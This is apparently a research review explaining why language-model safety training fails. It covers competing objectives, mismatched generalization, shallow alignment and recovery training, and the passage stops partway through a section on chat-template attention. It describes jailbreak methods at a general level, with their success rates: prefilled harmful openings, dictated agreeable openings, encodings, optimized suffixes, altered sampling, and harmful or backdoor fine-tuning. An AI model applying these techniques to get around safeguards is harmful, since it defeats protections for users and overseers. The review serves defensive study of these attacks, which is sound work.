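# Why safety training fails: explanations beyond competing objectives and mismatched generalization

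## The two-way account of safety failure and what could rival it

Safety training is the stage of development in which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) is taught to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output. It usually works. In a safety failure, the model gives harmful output that this training should have prevented, often because someone has reworded a request it would otherwise decline. Such a rewording is commonly called a jailbreak, or an attack.

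In 2023 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two causes of these failures. In some cases, another goal that developers trained into the model overrides safety. In others, the model is able to answer a kind of request that its safety training didn't cover. A large literature has built on this two-way account. Newer work, much of it based on looking inside models, offers other explanations, though some of them compete with the 2023 account much less than they first seem to.

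### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So each new token depends on the user's question and on the response prefix, which is the part of the response already written. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it sometimes picks less likely ones.

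The probabilities come from a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such a network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and that training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so researchers have to study a trained model to find out what it has learned.

Developers first pretrain a model by cutting off passages from a vast body of text and training it to predict the next token. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including toxic or dangerous text. Developers then train it on preferences. People compare or score responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual aims of this stage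 as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The preference data cover a much narrower range than the pretraining text.

Refusal is the most visible product of safety training, and it can be very reliable when requests are plainly worded. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A model that refused everything would score even better on this test, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

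Chat products put the conversation into a fixed format called the chat template. Marker tokens, which the user never sees, separate the user's turn from the assistant's and mark where the model should start responding. In a hosted product, the user can normally type only inside the user's turn, but people who run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can put any token anywhere.

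### Looking inside

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers at every token position. These are its activations. Such a list is a vector, so researchers can look for an activation direction: a direction in the model's internal state along which some property of the text, such as harmfulness, varies. The common recipe is to take pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences over all pairs in the set D:

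v = (1/|D|) Σ (a_with − a_without)

Researchers can then measure how closely a new prompt's activations line up with v, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for an unrelated one. They can also steer the model, which means adding v to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs, and see whether the output changes.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. *JailbreakLens* (2024) used probes for harmfulness to compare how different kinds of attack show up in a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the information affects the response. Steering is better evidence of an effect because it changes the activations.

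### Counting failures

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that end in harmful output. It depends heavily on how the output is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a second model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. On one target model, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed had merely translated the request back into English.

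The number of attempts matters too. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

Models also give some unsafe responses when no attack is used. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same requests in plain and attacked form. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the attacked ones, so the attacks added under eight points. These figures are rough, because on responses that people had labelled, the automated judge passed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones.

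### The two causes

The two-way account comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). They use "competing objectives" to mean that safety conflicts with another trained goal and the other goal wins. They identify two such goals: predicting text, which comes from pretraining, and following instructions.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" illustrates competing objectives mainly with an attack that asks the model to begin its response to a harmful request with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because the phrase looks harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such openings in pretraining text, so the most likely continuation is an answer to the harmful request. Developers deliberately trained the model both to follow harmless instructions and to continue text in likely ways.

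Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximizes. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, it has roughly this form, with β and γ as fixed weightings:

preference reward − β × (distance from the base model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The last two terms keep the model close to its pretrained behaviour even during safety training. Using a larger model or dataset does not remove them.

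Mismatched generalization is a safety failure on inputs that the model can handle but its safety training does not cover. An example is a harmful request written in a common text encoding. A large model learns the encoding during pretraining, but its safety training probably contains few or no harmful requests written that way. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model in the study, mostly could not read such requests, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. GPT-4 could read them, which made it vulnerable.

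The study tested these two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in spring 2023. The main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's adversarial testing. Every response was labelled by hand. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that received a harmful, on-topic answer.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 0% |
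| With a dictated agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| With a dictated neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| With a ban on refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| With the same ban turned into permission | 0% | 0% |
| Request and response both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Best combination of simple attacks | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

Neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer any of 317 further requests when asked plainly. At least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3.

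The paired rows of the table are better evidence about causes than the high numbers at the bottom that made the paper famous. On GPT-4, telling the model to open with a neutral greeting instead of an agreeable phrase cut the successes from seven requests to two. Reversing the ban on refusal wording cut them from eight to none. So the content of the added instruction matters, not just the presence of extra text. But the counts are small, and any theory in which the first words of a response steer the rest would predict the same drop. The agreeable opening never worked on Claude v1.3, so the comparison is uninformative for that model.

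The encoding results also don't fit mismatched generalization neatly. If unfamiliar input fully explained them, encoding the request alone should account for most of the effect, but on GPT-4 it succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 34% for encoding both the request and the response. Wei and colleagues inferred that the partly written response influences whether the model refuses, and noted that dictating the response's opening exploits the same property. Their textbook example of mismatched generalization therefore owes some of its success to a property that their textbook example of competing objectives also exploits.

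All of this is now out of date. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, while $58 was enough to find an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

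These figures measure whole products, though. FAR.AI notes that safeguards now include input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning, alongside refusal training. A blocked attack on a hosted product may therefore reveal nothing about what safety training did to the model, so research on causes relies on open-weight models.

Maple and colleagues found that their eight open-weight models responded unsafely to 35.7% of role-play and template attacks, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings and other changes to the surface of a request. Some of the models may have been unable to decode the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was in 2023, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish that from a refusal. The results therefore don't establish that developers have closed the coverage gaps and left the conflicts between goals.

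### Did the account claim to be complete?

Wei and colleagues "hypothesize" two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, but never state that every failure has one of these two causes. They call their work an early exploration and say that closed models limited them to indirect confirmation. They also leave it to future research to determine whether the results of safety training can be interpreted mechanistically.

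*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested the two causes mainly by using them to design attacks, and the attacks worked. That is good evidence that the principles are useful. It's weaker evidence that they correctly explain each success, since an attack designed on one principle may work for another reason, and it's no evidence that the list of causes is complete. The paper makes much bolder claims about remedies, arguing that scale alone would fix neither problem and that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

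Later papers have tended to separate the two causes more sharply than the original did. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the original account as one in which attacks succeed through either one cause or the other. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) goes further and sorts the attacks themselves into two types, neither of which would fit the original paper's combination attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reduces competing objectives to a conflict between "be helpful" and "be safe", leaving out the influence of pretraining. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) stays closer to the original in treating both causes as probably operating together in practice.

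### Causes in training and mechanisms in the model

Wei and colleagues said their two failure modes can be traced to "the level of data and training". A cause at that level concerns what developers rewarded or which inputs they covered. A mechanism is what happens inside the finished model when it fails: which signals rise or fall, at which token, and how they affect the output. These are different kinds of explanation, and one failure can have both.

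The same cause in training can also lead to different failures inside the model. Suppose a model answers a harmful request because safety training never covered its format. Harm recognition, the internal representation that a request is harmful, may have failed. Or it may have been intact, and the model failed at refusal execution, the step that turns recognition into a refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews earlier studies that separate recognition from execution. The two failures might need different repairs even though their cause in training is the same.

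A new explanation of why safety training fails can relate to the two existing causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, in one of four ways. It can restate one of them, describe the mechanism behind one, explain failures of both kinds, or name a cause that neither covers.

A model might decline dangerous chemistry questions in English but answer them in Welsh. A researcher could blame a "language gap in safety", because the safety training contained no Welsh. This explanation restates mismatched generalization, since it predicts the same failures and recommends the same repair, which is to add Welsh examples to the training.

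Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, "lack of robustness", to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They define it as regions of harmful content with too few training examples for safety to generalize well. This seems to differ from poor coverage only in that the coverage is thin instead of absent.

A second researcher looks inside the same model and finds an activation direction for danger that rises on English chemistry terms and stays flat on Welsh ones. The missing Welsh data remain the cause, and the finding describes the mechanism of mismatched generalization by which that gap leads the model to answer. It also supports a new prediction that if researchers artificially raise activation along that direction on a Welsh request, the refusal should return without new training data.

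Suppose a model's refusals depend on a single internal signal that fades as prompts get longer. A long role-play script gets past the refusals, and so does a long request in an odd file format, but short versions of both are refused. The two-way account would attribute the script's success to competing objectives and the file format's to mismatched generalization, even though prompt length explains both. The two causes might still describe the training fairly, but they would be a poor guide to which failures belong together.

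Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) provide some evidence of this kind in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They studied four open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type of attack that worked, they computed a vector, the average difference between the model's activations on requests with the attack and on the same requests without it. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations as it processed previously successful attacks of the same type and of other types.

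Subtracting any of the tested directions cut the attacks' average success rate from 100% to below 14%, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. The effect carried over between attacks that Wei and colleagues had attributed to different causes. Adding the directions to plain harmful requests also produced failures far more often than adding a random vector did.

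This is a strong hint of a shared mechanism, but the evidence has a major gap because Ball and colleagues left out the standard text encodings, which are the clearest cases of mismatched generalization. It is also still unclear what the shared component represents.

Neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization covers damage done to a model after safety training. Suppose a company rounds off a model's weights so that it fits on a phone, and the compressed model answers plain English requests that the original declined. Nobody added a rival instruction, and safety training covered exactly these requests.

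Nguyen and colleagues report a result that may not fit the two-way account. They gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with the same wording and an ordinary temperature setting. According to their stricter judge, half of the requests drew a harmful response at least once, though the outputs also included incoherent and irrelevant text. A defender of the two-way account could reply that this is still a case of competing objectives, because InstructGPT-style training penalizes distance from the base model and so always leaves some chance of the old behaviour.

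That reply shows that competing objectives can be read loosely enough to cover every possible failure, since something other than safety prevails in any harmful answer. A stricter reading keeps both causes testable. A failure caused by competing objectives should disappear when the rival instruction is removed, and one caused by mismatched generalization should disappear once safety training covers inputs of that kind. The repeated requests to Llama 2 were in plain English and contained no rival instruction, so on the stricter reading their success looks like some other kind of failure, although outsiders can't check exactly which requests Meta's safety training covered.

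It is also unclear how several newer explanations relate to the two causes. One is shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Another ties refusal to the assistant persona, the default character a model learns after pretraining. Both could explain how competing objectives cause failures, since a prompt that dictates the response's opening or assigns the model a role gives an instruction that the model follows. Either could also extend to mismatched generalization, if the same weakness appeared on inputs that merely look unfamiliar.

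## Safety training that changes mainly the first words of a response

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in their first few words. Given 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model from Google opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that these stock phrases account for most of the models' safety, and calls this shallow alignment. If a response begins with anything other than a refusal, safety training has barely changed how the model writes the rest.

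### A refusal opening is nearly enough

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, often answers harmful requests. Qi and colleagues started the responses of two base models with the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. GPT-4 scored the responses on a five-point scale, and only those with the worst score counted as harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base, harmful | Gemma 7B base, harmful |
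|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it, and the base models learned this pattern in pretraining. The more clearly a response begins with a refusal, the less likely the model is to go on to answer. It may still answer after an apology alone, but it is very unlikely to after an apology followed by "but I cannot."

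So safety training could take a shortcut by making a refusal opening likely and leaving the rest of the response to the model's existing tendencies. The experiment doesn't show that real safety training takes this shortcut, so Qi and colleagues had to compare models before and after training to find out.

### Measuring the change at each position

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's:

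KL at position t = Σ P(v | c) × log [P(v | c) / B(v | c)], summed over all tokens v

Here P is the chat model's probability for a token and B is the base model's. The context c is the request and the first t − 1 tokens of the response. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

In a simplified case, only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer, and the base model gives the refusal token a 5% chance. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 2.65 if the chat model gives that token a 95% chance, and about 0.001 if the chat model gives it a 6% chance.

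Qi and colleagues made this comparison at each token of harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had already written. The value at position 20 therefore reflects how differently the two models would continue after 19 tokens of a harmful answer. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones.

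This is suggestive, but as Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence measures the size of a difference, not whether the difference makes the model safer. It also reflects every other difference between a chat model and its base model, including those from training in tone and layout. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

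The fading pattern also appears outside safety. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the differences between chat and base models fade as a response gets longer. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues had proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that training after pretraining mostly changes the format in which a model interacts with users. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* follows up by isolating the part of alignment that its method can reproduce through simple restyling of tokens. Shallow safety alignment may therefore be one case of a general effect of chat training.

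### What happens without the opening

A more direct test is to remove the refusal opening. People who run open-weight models can write the start of a response themselves, and in 2024 Anthropic's developer interface also allowed this for Claude. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the share of requests for which Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output rose from almost none to 42.1%. It was 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty.

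Many of the chat model's "safe" continuations, the remaining 43%, seem to have been weak answers that a model without safety training would also give, rather than evidence of deeper safety. The Llama 2 base model, with no opening supplied, reached the judge's top harm score on only 68.6% of requests, though the two tests aren't quite comparable.

Qi and colleagues extend the explanation to two other classes of attack. One adds a string of text to the request that an algorithm has tuned to make an agreeable opening more likely. The other changes the sampling settings, which makes unlikely first tokens more common. Shallow alignment would also explain why Llama 2, in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, gave harmful responses to half of their plain requests at least once in 100 tries. If safety depends on a few early tokens, enough tries will eventually produce an opening that leads to a harmful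 response. Confirming this would require checking where those responses first departed from a refusal.

### The chance of turning back

A model that has started to comply can still switch to refusing. If it has a fixed chance r of switching at each token, the probability that it does so within n tokens is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Within 200 tokens, that probability is about 18% if r is 0.1% and about 87% if r is 1%.

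A tenfold change in r greatly affects safety but would barely change the KL divergence at each position. In the simplified case with two possible tokens, raising the chance of turning back from 0.1% to 1% adds a divergence of about 0.014 per position. On a chart where the first token scores 2.65, this would look like a flat line near zero, even though it adds up to about 2.8 over 200 tokens. A model's safety training could therefore look shallow on such a chart even if the model usually recovers. Supplying a harmful opening and observing how the model continues gives better evidence of depth.

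The fixed chance per token is a simplification, since a model may be more likely to switch to refusing at the end of a sentence than in the middle of one. The switch can also come too late. Even at 1% per token, half of all responses would continue for about 69 tokens or more before it, which might be enough to convey something dangerous.

### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues offer an informal explanation. In one part of safety training, the model imitates responses people wrote, and people don't naturally write a response that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. Another part scores responses the model generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it almost never gets penalized for what it would write after one.

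In the extreme case, training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, so any measure based on the model's own output would rate the model perfectly safe.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a theorem. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's preferences.) Young assumes that training minimizes the expected harm of a complete response, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens. The harm term's pressure on the model at position t is then the average, over the openings the model tends to produce, of

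Cov(h_t, gradient of log P(y_t | earlier tokens))

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen token y_t more likely. The covariance is large when some tokens lead to much more harm than others. At the first position, the choice between a refusal and an answer may determine whether the response is harmful. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, almost any next token leads to the same harmful result, so the covariance is close to zero and training changes little at that position.

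Young defines the "harm horizon" as the position after which harm is settled, and proves that the pressure beyond it is zero. In less clear-cut cases, the pressure at a position can grow no faster than the square root of its "harm information", the share of the variation in harm that the choice of token there resolves. On this view, shallow alignment is the best solution to the objective developers set, so more data or better optimization wouldn't fix it unless the objective changed too.

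The exact result requires that a response's harmfulness never changes after the horizon. A model with some chance of recovering after that point doesn't meet this condition, so training should weakly push it to recover more often. But if the chance is tiny, the push is too, so the theorem is probably most useful for explaining why a weak tendency to recover stays weak.

Because a model uses the same weights at every position, training aimed at the opening also shifts the probabilities later in the response. Young shows that, under the theory's assumptions, these later shifts are unrelated to harm. The theory therefore predicts that late in a harmful answer, the chat model should differ from the base model but be no more likely to recover and refuse. The leftover divergence that Bach and colleagues found would fit this prediction, but they would need to measure recovery at the same positions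 to confirm it.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Language models tend to continue whatever they have begun, a tendency the paper calls autoregressive consistency. When a developer trains a model on a full refusal, the model can already predict most of the refusal from its opening, so it learns little from the later tokens.

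Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point. They measured these probabilities for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off around 0.5, where the bound in the proof is too loose to rule anything out. They present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption, which seems fair. The idea is plausible, but the theorem describes an idealized model.

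Bach and colleagues also argue that the training signal weakens over the course of a response, because the later a token comes, the fewer predictions it influences. That reasoning would apply to any training on text, including training that clearly changes how models write long answers, so I don't expect it to explain the safety pattern by itself.

The preference data used in training may also contribute to this problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one is often in its early tokens. If the people or models comparing two responses can tell from the first line which is better, the rest of the text adds little to what the model learns.

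Young's theory implies that where training changes a response should depend on where the decision about harm falls. *ShallowDefend* (2026) provides some support. Its training method has the model assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. The divergence that training caused was spread across the assessment instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens. It peaked near the token that states the decision, then faded. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so the decision remained a weak point, although training had also made the reply after it more robust.

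### Training on recoveries

If models can't recover because they never practise it, the obvious remedy is practice. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. The full objective was to minimize

α × E[−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

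The second term trains the model to keep giving its original responses y′ to harmless requests x′, so that it stays useful. The weighting α was 0.2. Half of the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. When k is above zero, the text is incoherent because it switches abruptly from instructions to an apology, so neither human writers nor the model itself would normally produce such examples.

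Meta hasn't published its training pipeline for Llama 2, so Qi and colleagues applied this as extra training to the finished chat model. The table gives the attack success rates before and after.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Harmful opening of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
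| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized added text, first request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized added text, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by 1.3 points or less. But Llama 2 was already weak at mathematics and coding, so the tests of those skills could hardly have shown a large loss. The model also remained vulnerable to people who deliberately fine-tuned it on harmful data.

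To check whether any extra safety training would have helped as much, Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on plain refusals. Harmful openings of 25 to 100 tokens still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time, compared with 4% to 21% after training with recovery examples. The improvement therefore came from training the model to recover, not just from training it on more refusals.

### How deep is deep enough?

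*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines how far into a response recovery training should reach. It treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Some states contain harmful text and others contain refusals. A language model counts as safe if the probability of ever reaching a harmful state stays below a chosen limit.

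Kao and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which repeated training makes a refusal state almost impossible to leave. In one example, where the tolerance is 1% and each training step has 90% of the effect of the one before, 65 training steps (not tokens) are enough. The update rule can push probabilities above one, which they correct by rescaling. They add that several models working together could make up for shallower training in each, because the group can refuse even when one member doesn't.

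In the framework, a model that has refused never goes on to produce harmful text, but Lyu and colleagues show that real models can do so when someone else edits the response. They inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B then produced harmful output more than 75% of the time.

They also tested whether recovery training fixes this. The table gives the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat for each length of harmful passage, averaged over three runs.

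| Extra training | Where the harmful passage stands | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | Start of response | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Plain refusals | Inside a refusal | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | Start of response | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | Inside a refusal | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
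| Recovery from passages inside refusals | Start of response | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Recovery from passages inside refusals | Inside a refusal | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Learning to recover from harmful openings only partly helps a model recover from harmful passages elsewhere in a response. Training on the harder case, in which the harmful passage interrupts a refusal, closes most of the gap and only slightly weakens recovery at the start of the response. It also cut the success rate of attacks using optimized added text from 34.5% to 2.5%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that training should teach a model to abandon harmful text wherever it appears, rather than aim for depth.

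Lyu and colleagues didn't replicate the original method exactly. They began every recovery example with 50 harmful tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the number and included ordinary refusals. That variety might have produced a more robust model.

Young's theory leads to a similar remedy, a penalty at every position for failing to turn back. Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to a penalty of size β is to add β to the log-odds of turning back. Raising the chance per token from 0.1% to 1% takes a β of about 2.3, and raising it from 0.1% to 50% takes about 6.9. Each increase moves the model further from its base model, at more positions, which could reduce its fluency or knowledge. If the base model almost never turns back, the penalty needed may be impractically large. *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, the published version of Kao and colleagues' work, still describes the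 best depth as an open question.

The weakness appears to have persisted after Llama 2, and several other remedies seem to reduce it. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful response succeeded 47.5% of the time. Bach and colleagues cut this to 0.2% by penalizing, at every step, tokens that were more likely under the base model than under the chat model. This requires running both models at once, so they also developed a training method with a similar aim, which reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues disrupt the internal signal behind a model's refusal and train the model to rebuild the refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) restores refusal mid-response without retraining.

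### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

The other remedy in Qi and colleagues' paper leaves safety shallow but protects the first few tokens during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Even harmless data can weaken refusals, and harmful data weakens them very quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights and to 87.9% after six. The model's behavior changed most at the first few tokens.

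Their alternative objective limits those changes. For each training example it minimizes

−Σ (2/β_t) × log σ(β_t × log [P(y_t | c) / A(y_t | c)]), summed over positions t

A is the probability under the original safety-trained model, P is the probability under the model being fine-tuned, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β_t controls how strongly the objective keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original at each token position. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that.

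During training, each token's weight starts at 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was originally, its weight falls to about 0.02 at positions two to five of the response, but only to 0.89 at later positions. The model can therefore keep learning the body of its new responses while its opening words stay mostly the same.

After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 4.6% of requests with the constraint and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint also worked fairly well when the training data taught the model to be absolutely obedient, or to give harmful answers whenever a secret trigger appeared. In those tests, the models gave harmful responses to between 1.9% and 10.9% of requests, compared with 79.5% to 90.9% without the constraint.

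The models still learned most of what they could from harmless datasets. The clearest drop was in grade-school mathematics, where Llama 2 scored 37.4% instead of 41.7%, though Gemma's score did not fall.

These results are good evidence that the first five tokens matter a lot for plain requests. They don't show that the protected model stays safe after a harmful opening, because the objective never trains it to recover from one. The method is also useful only to companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, because someone who has downloaded the weights can choose the ordinary objective instead.

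### Conflict or uncovered input?

Shallow alignment is hard to classify because it fits both competing objectives and mismatched generalization. In Wei and colleagues' main example of competing objectives, the prompt dictates an agreeable opening for the model's response. Shallow alignment helps explain why the opening matters. Safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, while the tendency to continue likely text acts on all of them, so the opening often determines which objective the rest of the response follows.

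But a harmful opening can also count as a case that safety training never covered. Young describes the model as continuing from a region where it received no alignment training, and this description is very close to mismatched generalization.

Whether mismatched generalization can explain why a model answers a request after a harmful opening depends on what "input" means. If the input is only the user's request, it can't, because safety training clearly covers a plain English request that the model reliably refuses. If the input is everything the model conditions on, it includes the model's own partial output. The same request followed by "I cannot" and the same request followed by the first line of an answer are then different inputs, and ordinary safety training covers only the first.

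The broader meaning more accurately reflects how the model computes its next token. But nearly every harmful response passes through a stage where the model has begun to comply, and training covers that stage poorly. Under that meaning, mismatched generalization would apply to some degree to almost every safety failure, so the term would be of little use for distinguishing between them.

Training methods that use pairs of preferred and rejected responses partly cover what comes after a harmful opening, because the rejected response can be a harmful answer. But this training only makes the harmful words less likely and never demonstrates a refusal from that point. According to Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the later tokens also contribute little to the training.

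On the stricter reading of the two causes, removing a cause should remove the failure. When someone writes a harmful opening into the model's response, there is no rival instruction to remove. Covering such openings in training cut the attack's success rate from 57.0% to 4.5% for 40-token openings, while training on more plain refusals had almost no effect. This favours the explanation that safety training had not covered these inputs, provided that "input" includes a partly written response.

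Conflict between objectives still seems to play some part. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, 3.8% of attacks succeeded when they supplied 25 harmful tokens and 9.0% when they supplied 50, even though all the recovery examples in training had exactly 50. If coverage were all that mattered, the model should have done best at 50. A longer harmful passage apparently makes the model more inclined to continue it, even at the length that training covered. However, if the judge also read the supplied passage, it might have been more likely to count attacks with longer passages as successful.

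Shallow alignment explains what follows a bad opening better than it explains the opening itself. The opening needs no explanation when an attacker writes it. But when a request arrives inside a role-play script or an unusual encoding, the model is usually free to begin with a refusal, and it fails to do so at the position where safety training has its strongest effect. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't extend to every vulnerability, and their results show this limit. After recovery training, supplied openings worked less than 5% of the time, but optimized text in the request, which has to get the model to write a bad opening itself, still worked 18% to 19% of the time.

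## Safety decisions tied to the chat template

Unless someone else writes the opening of a response, the model chooses its first word right after processing the last token of the chat template. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the choice between refusing and answering depends mostly on information collected at the template tokens between the request and the response. If so, an attack only has to disturb the information that reaches those few tokens.

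In Llama 3, the part of the template between the user's request and the model's reply is five tokens long. These tokens end the user's turn, open a new one, name "assistant" as the speaker, close that label and add a blank line. They are the same in every conversation, but their activations vary because activations at each position can depend on earlier tokens. Activations can't depend on later tokens, so only the template tokens after a request can carry information about it.

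### Attention at the end of the prompt

Language models move information between positions through attention heads, and each layer has several. At position t, a head gives every position i up to t a weight A(t, i). The weights add up to one, and the head outputs

Σ A(t, i) × v(i), summed over positions i

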